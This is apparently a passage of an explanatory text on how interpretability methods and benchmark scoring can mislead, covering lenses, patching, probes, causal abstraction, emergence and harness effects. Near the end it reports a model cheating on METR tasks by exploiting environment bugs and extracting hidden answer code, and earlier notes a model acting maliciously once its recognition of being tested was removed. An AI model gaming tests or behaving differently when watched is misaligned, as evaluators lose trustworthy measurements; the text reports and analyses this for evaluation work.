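"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also reports a causal test, in which the researchers found the directions in the state that mattered most to the tuned lens, then erased them in the model by setting them to their average values. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. The two outputs also tended to shift in similar ways, especially in later layers. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses. But it can't show which layer did the lookup in the Paris example,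 since erasing "France" would lower the score of "Paris" in both the lens and the model, whichever layer it was.

A later method tries to avoid anticipating the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the trained correction with an average of measured effects. They calculated how a small change in the state at one layer changes the final state, at the same position in the text and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer:

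Jacobian lens = U · norm(J h(ℓ))

If J changes nothing, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because "France" makes the model more likely to say "France" in many contexts but leads to "Paris" only in certain ones. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts like this.

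The Jacobian lens is itself a channel that misses some of what the model computes. It can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers it shows little but noise. Either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read them. To investigate, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and measured, without the lens, how close the resulting state was to each country's. In early layers, the state shifted in line with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it jumped to one country or the other. The lens begins to show meaningful words at about the same depth, so something in the model probably does change there, but earlier layers could still contain words that the lens misses.

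### The measure of a patch

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. For example, they run the model on "Juana and Kristi met. Kristi gave a mango to", where the next word should be "Juana", and save the activations. They then run it on the same text with "Juana gave" instead of "Kristi gave", where the next word should be "Kristi", but replace the activation at one place with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Juana", the copied activation carries information about who should receive the mango.

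The size of the effect depends on the measure. Let d be the logit of "Juana" minus the logit of "Kristi". If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "Juana" is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Here are two patches that each raise d by 2:

| Logit difference | Probability of "Juana" | Log probability of "Juana" | Log probability of "Kristi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 2 | 0.50 → 0.88 | −0.69 → −0.13 | −0.69 → −2.13 |
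| 6 → 8 | 0.9975 → 0.9997 | −0.0025 → −0.0003 | −6.00 → −8.00 |

The first patch changes the probability of "Juana" nearly 180 times as much as the second does. The second patch looks just as unimportant when measured by the log probability of "Juana", but slightly more important than the first when measured by the log probability of "Kristi".

Measuring effects in probabilities can also create the kind of removable interaction that Loftus found in memory research. Suppose two components each raise d by 2, so that their effects add on the logit scale wherever d starts. If d starts at 0, the first raises the probability by 0.38 and the second by only 0.10, so they seem redundant. If d starts at −4, the first adds 0.10 and the second 0.38, so they seem to reinforce each other.

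Logit differences avoid this distortion, but they track only two tokens. A patch that made the model answer "Pedro" would not change d if it left the other two logits unchanged. Reporting the logit difference together with some measure of change in the whole distribution is safer.

Many studies count how often a patch changes the model's top answer. This count misses any effect too small to change which answer ranks first. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for the capital, the language or the continent. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. A failure at the original strength therefore didn't show that the concept had no influence on the answer.

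### When later layers compensate

Researchers also test components by ablation: they replace a component's output with zero or an average value and measure the effect on the model's output. If later components compensate for the change, the measured effect can be much smaller than the component's normal contribution.

In tests of factual recall, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, a layer that moves information between positions in the text, another attention layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely answer. When an ablation has already weakened that answer, these layers lower it less, which also hides part of the damage. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training,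 so compensation doesn't require training with missing parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the units within attention layers, in several families of models on ordinary text. The rest of the network usually compensated for only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. The final normalisation alone restored up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

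A simplified example shows how this can happen without any later layer responding. Suppose the state before normalisation is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, and the logit difference is ten times the first number divided by the length, or 6. One head contributed (3, 0.8) to this state. If the divisor stayed at 10, removing the head would lower the logit difference by 3. But the remaining state, (3, 7.2), has a length of only 7.8, so the logit difference is 3.85. It falls by 2.15 instead of 3, which means the smaller divisor offsets 28 per cent of the loss.

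This resembles Powers's tracking experiments, where compensation also hid the effect of a disturbance, but in a network researchers can switch the compensation off. Holding the normalisation and all later components at their values from the original run gives the head's direct effect, which shows what it contributed to the original answer. Letting them respond gives the total effect, which shows what the model would do without the head. The difference between the two effects is the repair.

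Gurnee and colleagues used the same remedy for a related problem, in which later layers pass on an effect by an unexpected route. They estimated how the model represents an unspoken concept, such as the country in a question about "the country with the Great Wall", and split this representation into two parts. The first part, which a few of the lens's word directions could express, typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's first part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. The success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6 per cent when they held the first part at its original values, so that later layers couldn't rebuild it from the remainder.

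### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for a representation of truth, they might collect one layer's activations for sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each sentence true or false, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the layer contains information that distinguishes true sentences from false ones, at least in that data.

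A probe trained to detect one property may have learned another that correlates with it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that the label "widely believed by experts" would fit much of the same data as "true". They also describe a well-known truth probe that worked on affirmative sentences but didn't generalize to negated ones, although later work has solved much of this problem.

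The choice of labels can also change the apparent form of the representation. Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and then looked for the state of the board in its activations. They needed non-linear probes when they labelled the squares black or white, but linear probes worked when they labelled each square by whether its disc belonged to the player about to move.

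A correctly labeled probe may decode information that the network doesn't use, so researchers change that information and watch the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this with short passages that didn't include the name of their language. They asked the model to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the language changed partway through. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The results followed the same pattern across eight passages.

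The lens can also miss information that the network uses. When the model continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke its lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer. The model must have represented length in some other form when it continued the passage.

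Causal tests have their own confounds. For example, an intervention may change more than the concept it targets. In the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, but the direction for "spider" might already have included some of the direction for "8". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

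Another confound is that the intervention can open a path that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose two numbers in a state are a and b. The first is 1 if the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary text, but later layers would choose a plural verb if it were positive and a singular verb if it were negative. An investigator exchanges information along the diagonal between a and b. A feminine subject gives the state (1, 0), whose part along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and a masculine subject gives (−1, 0), whose part is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing one part with the other gives

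(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

Now b is −1 and the verb becomes singular. The subject's gender doesn't affect the verb's number in ordinary use, but this result makes it seem to. Checking a and b separately would expose the mistake, because changing a alone does nothing and b never varies on ordinary texts.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports spurious results of this kind, including one in which the subject's gender appeared to control the verb's number. Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. Critics argued in 2023 that these interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations could still predict and control the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model works without intervention.

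### Many explanations of one network

Several incompatible explanations may pass every test even if the measure is sound, nothing compensates for the interventions, and the interventions use only normal pathways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output, and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

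Even this function has several possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether A is 1 without B, or B without A:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

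The middle columns show that the two algorithms calculate different things on the way to the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues tried the two main strategies for explaining networks. In the first, they deleted neurons and connections to find every sub-network, or circuit, that still computed XOR on its own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

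In the second strategy, they began with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each assignment with interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. 159 assignments passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

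As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

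These totals probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four input combinations, so a proposed gate has little to match. With six hidden neurons, many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, and one could treat some of them as versions of a single explanation. The evidence from interchange interventions is harder to dismiss, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed perfectly. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run a complete search on a large language model, so it isn't known how many valid explanations one would find there.

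Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. They point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, although the two describe different underlying quantities. That comparison works best when the explanations predict the same results for every new experiment. If two explanations of a network predict different results for some untested input or intervention, they can't both be right.

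### Any algorithm can fit if the map is free

The XOR experiment matched algorithms to individual neurons or groups of neurons. In large networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map to the state and look for the variable in the new coordinates. They then:

1. run the network on two inputs and apply the map to both states
2. copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable from one state into the other
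3. undo the map and let the network continue
4. check whether its answer matches what the algorithm would give after the same change

Researchers train the map to make the answers match as often as possible. The share of matches is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If it is high, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Under the paper's assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer. Because different inputs produce different states, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from a state,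 calculate any variable the algorithm needs, and give the result its own coordinates. After the exchange, the inverse map can produce a state that leads the network to the required answer. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, just as the function t could account for any difference between f and g at the start.

Their experiments show that researchers can find such maps in practice. They gave Pythia language models sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi and looked for a map to an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet a non-linear map gave near-perfect accuracy in the middle layer of models of every size before training, when the weights were still random.

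In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked well in the first layers and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network held the intermediate comparisons. Non-linear maps removed this evidence because, with them, the algorithm fitted all the layers almost equally well.

### How restrictions make explanations testable

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that these came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and that their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, but that there was no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.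 The restriction is therefore reasonable for now, though searching mainly with linear tools makes non-linear representations harder to find.

Restricting the maps to linear ones isn't sufficient either. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so the maps themselves may have computed part of the answer. *Parasite Features* found that some kinds of linear map can produce spurious pathways, while maps limited to rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. Showing that requires the further assumption that each variable has its own separate block of coordinates.

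Testing on new cases is a stronger check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on some names and tested it on others, it no longer worked. It had evidently learned particular names rather than a general way to find the order of names in the model. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Another check is to apply the method to an untrained network. If it finds the algorithm there too, the algorithm probably comes from the method rather than the network.

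The exchange of France for China was a test of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the directions for the two countries from general text before asking any of the questions, and they used the same exchange for every question. A map fitted to questions about capitals could succeed on those questions without capturing anything general about France, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to work for languages or continents. Such exchanges worked in only about half of all trials, even at double strength, and they worked poorly for small numbers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

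Restrictions and new cases narrow the set of possible maps, as the assumption of additivity did in conjoint measurement, so that a proposed algorithm can fail, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. An algorithm that keeps predicting the results of new interventions through a simple, fixed map has much better support than one that needs a new map for each task.

### Deciding what an internal state means

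An internal state can predict and cause a model's answers without having the role that researchers attribute to it. Friedman and Duede argue this for attempts to find beliefs in language models. A lawyer may act on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. Acceptance guides what a person says and does, as belief does, so a state that represents acceptance could pass the same probe and causal test. But acceptance may change when only the practical stakes change, whereas belief should change with the evidence and not with the stakes alone. To tell them apart, investigators have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe behaviour across many situations.

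Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through the electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce local ones. They then applied local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had not revealed.

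The argument is philosophical and includes no new experiments on language models, but the Spanish passages support it. The lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language or just continuing the text, and only comparing the tasks showed where that representation mattered. Gurnee and colleagues could compare them because they combined internal interventions with varied behavioural tests, which is close to what Friedman and Duede recommend.

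Behaviour alone can be misleading. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously when it had not before.

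## When does a test score reflect the scoring rule or answer format instead of the model?

Most claims about what AI models can do come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The output channel includes the wording of the tasks, the answer format, the software that runs the model and the scoring rule. Testers chose most of these, so unlike a psychologist studying sensation, they can vary one part, rerun the same model and see whether the score changes.

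### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models wouldn't predict it. In arithmetic, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose sharply. This matters for safety because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

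Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule could produce such a jump. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all L tokens right is

exact match = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

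| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first model gets half of its tokens right, but it would score zero on about nine out of ten 100-problem tests. A model that improved steadily from one row to the next would seem to gain the ability late and quickly.

The scoring rule is a power function, like the response stage in magnitude estimation, but here the tester knows the exponent. The formula is only approximate because token errors are not independent. For example, if a model got either every token right or every token wrong in each answer, exact match would equal per-token accuracy.

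Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. Using more test problems, they found that even the small models scored above chance on exact match.

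"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gives a point if the model's most probable option is correct. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those rules. For a more direct test, the researchers took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. The jumps disappeared under this rule. The researchers also created jumps in image networks by choosing a sharp enough scoring rule, although they knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

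A jump under exact match is a valid result if someone needs whole answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. But the choice of rule can change which model looks better. Suppose model A has a per-token accuracy of 0.90 on every problem, while model B has 0.99 on half the problems and 0.75 on the rest. Over ten tokens, A averages fewer errors (1 compared with 1.3), but B gets more answers entirely right (48 per cent compared with 35). The ranking can reverse for the same reason as in the happiness surveys.

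### Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell, but on the other four they stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

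On the two exams, the probability of the correct option also began to rise only below a threshold. This is better evidence of a real change than a jump in accuracy, because a continuous measure should pick up small gains that accuracy misses. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that this doesn't always mean the model is getting better at the task. For example, a model that puts 70 per cent on a random option out of four and 10 per cent on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it spreads its probability evenly instead, the score improves to 0.75, although the model is no better at identifying the correct option. Similar changes in confidence could explain some of the smoothness in the LaMDA test.

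Continuous measures don't always make performance predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens. The tester converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of the available options, and then checks whether the correct option has the highest probability.

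On one benchmark, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the probability of the correct answer was divided by the total probability of the answer options, this was true of only 40 per cent. Scoring by accuracy weakened the relationship further, and switching to the Brier score did not restore it. The division weakens the relationship because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. The correct answer has become more probable, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Because the score depends on more than one probability, rescaling it cannot recover the probability of the correct answer.

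Most studies also train only one model of each size, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 random starting points for each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. The share of successes rose gradually with size, so training one network per size could show either smooth improvement or a sudden jump, depending on which group each network fell into. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

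They found a similar split on MMLU. They reset the last attention layer and the unembedding of a small Qwen2.5 model to random values, then trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, repeating this 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, one group of models scored near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The first group hadn't learned to answer in the required format. A model three times as large learned the format every time. The split also appeared in the loss, so thresholding didn't cause it, but much of the difference between the groups came from the answer format rather than knowledge of the subjects.

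This doesn't show that format explains the threshold Du and colleagues found. Their models improved smoothly on a reading test with a format much like MMLU's, and the researchers attributed the difference to question difficulty. Resetting the last layers may also make format failures more common than they are in ordinary training.

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once. Averaging can also hide jumps, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits the loss by example and by direction of change in the weights to look for breakthroughs that the overall curve doesn't show. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden abilities but not all, and that we don't yet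 know which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does. A jump that passes all of these checks is much harder to attribute to the test.

### Probabilities, first tokens and written answers

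To find out whether a language model has learned that "keys" takes a plural verb, testers can compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or they can ask it which of two sentences is better English. The second method also requires the model to understand the question and express a comparison, so the model could fail it while still assigning the right probabilities. Hu and Levy made this argument in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023).

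Probabilities can also mislead if the tester reads them at a point where the model may not be giving its answer. In a common method for multiple-choice tests, the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. But a chat model may start its reply with another token. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.95, because the model is about to write "I can't answer that", while "B" has probability 0.002 and the other three options have less. The tester records B as the model's choice, although the model would almost always decline to answer.

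Wang and colleagues compared the two methods in *My Answer is C* (2024) and found that the first token often did not match the answer that instruction-tuned models went on to write. The first token was also more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were similarly robust only for Mistral, the one tested model whose first token matched its written answer.

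*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Gemma4-31B-it, using free-form maths problems instead of option letters. The model gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. When forced to start with each of its top twenty tokens in turn, it solved nearly as many problems with the unlikely openings as with the likely ones. In the version without instruction training, forcing the twentieth token reduced the success rate from 70 to 55 per cent. After instruction training, the first-token probability seems to reflect how the model tends to phrase its answers much more than its chance of solving the problem.

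These results don't contradict Hu and Levy. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" measures the prediction the tester is interested in, but the probability of "B" at the start of a reply reflects the model's choice only if the model answers with a letter straight away. A tester who wants to know what users will see should read the written answer.

### When the format favours some models

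A test may also require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. Suppose a small model can solve 60 per cent of the questions and a large one 80 per cent. The small model gives its answers in a valid form 30 per cent of the time and the large one 95 per cent, whether or not they can solve the question. Their scores are 18 and 76 per cent, so a 20-point gap in ability becomes a 58-point gap in the results. Hu and Frank warned of this problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), and the Qwen2.5 experiment is a newer example. The size of the effect still depends on the scale, since a change of scale can remove an interaction like this one.

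Answer format affects large models too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that limiting the length of answers can reverse which models do better, and that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7 per cent of benchmark problems. Such reversals are more serious than a general rise or fall in scores because they matter even to a tester who only wants to rank the models.

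### Does the software hide ability or supply it?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Software called a harness passes each screen to the model, carries out its moves and decides what it can remember. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark published scores for the same model with two harnesses:

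| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations to fit in the model's memory. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Even without extra reasoning, Astra did far better with the adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

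A tester can rescore saved answers under a different rule, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's arithmetic. Rescoring wouldn't work for ARC Prize's games, because the harness affects what the model sees before its next move, and therefore which move it makes. The harness is part of a feedback loop, like the path from the stick to the cursor in Powers's experiments, so ARC Prize had to rerun the games to learn what the adapter would change.

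OpenAI has argued that a harness can hide a model's ability. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays to see where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, went wrong. This led OpenAI to examine attempts by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), much of Sol's confusion came from the harness, which discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The recorded moves could show that Sol was confused, but changing the harness was a much better test of the cause.

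OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but its argument is reasonable. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and it keeps these settings on in its own products. People who play the games also remember their plans from one move to the next. But the Standard harness gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, and a model with better judgment about what to write down would do better. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness.

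Whether the adapter reveals ability or supplies it therefore depends on what counts as the system. The adapter supplies some of the memory if the system is the model with only its own notes, but the Standard harness removes a working part if the system is the product customers use. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run programs, and described that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

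Comparisons between models are meaningless unless the models use the same harness. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize now reports both conditions for each model. It doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks.

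### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

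| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, given its tendency to break them. Counting them as successes measures how often it passes by any means. Neither method directly measures what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Leaving out the cheating attempts measures this only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could have solved and tasks it couldn't.

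Suppose a model could honestly solve 60 out of 100 tasks, and cheats successfully on 40:

| When it cheats | Cheating fails | Left out | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on tasks it can't solve | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Equally often on both kinds | 36% | 60% | 76% |

Counting cheating as failure is right in the first case and leaving it out is right in the second, but you can't tell from the scores alone which case applies. For Sol, excluding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

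METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believed that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate what Sol can do without cheating, testers would have to fix the bugs or clarify the rules and rerun the tasks. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules could at least reduce the cheating.

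The time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a new set of tasks and new testing software. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. These opposite changes made progress appear faster, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

A score also depends on what the model is allowed to do before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour when it can't reason in writing first. This range doesn't measure Astra's horizon under ordinary conditions, nor does it show how much written reasoning adds, because the tasks differ from METR's.

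### Tests that reject correct solutions

A scoring rule can also be wrong about individual answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code changes pass a set of automatic tests. OpenAI noticed that the best scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It audited the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

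The audit covered the problems most likely to have flaws, so the second percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 16 per cent of all the problems are flawed, since 0.276 × 0.594 is 0.164. If models always failed those problems, the highest possible score would be under 84 per cent, and a score of 80.9 would be close to that limit. A slowdown near the limit would then be little evidence of whether models were still getting better at programming.

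The ceiling may not be exact, because a model might pass a flawed test by happening to match the details the test requires. A model that had seen the official solution during training would be more likely to match those details than one that wrote an equally good solution of its own. Passing these problems may therefore reflect recall of the original code more than programming skill. A working solution and a broken one get the same score if the tests reject both, so the auditors had to examine the problems themselves.

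The replacement benchmark needed such checks too. OpenAI encouraged people to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited it, using records of the models' attempts to look for flawed tasks.

### What are benchmarks supposed to measure?

Many benchmarks define their target too loosely to show whether a given part of the channel belongs in the measurement. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 experts. According to Khanbayov and colleagues' summary of the review, benchmark designers often define what they are measuring only loosely, and statistical testing is rare.

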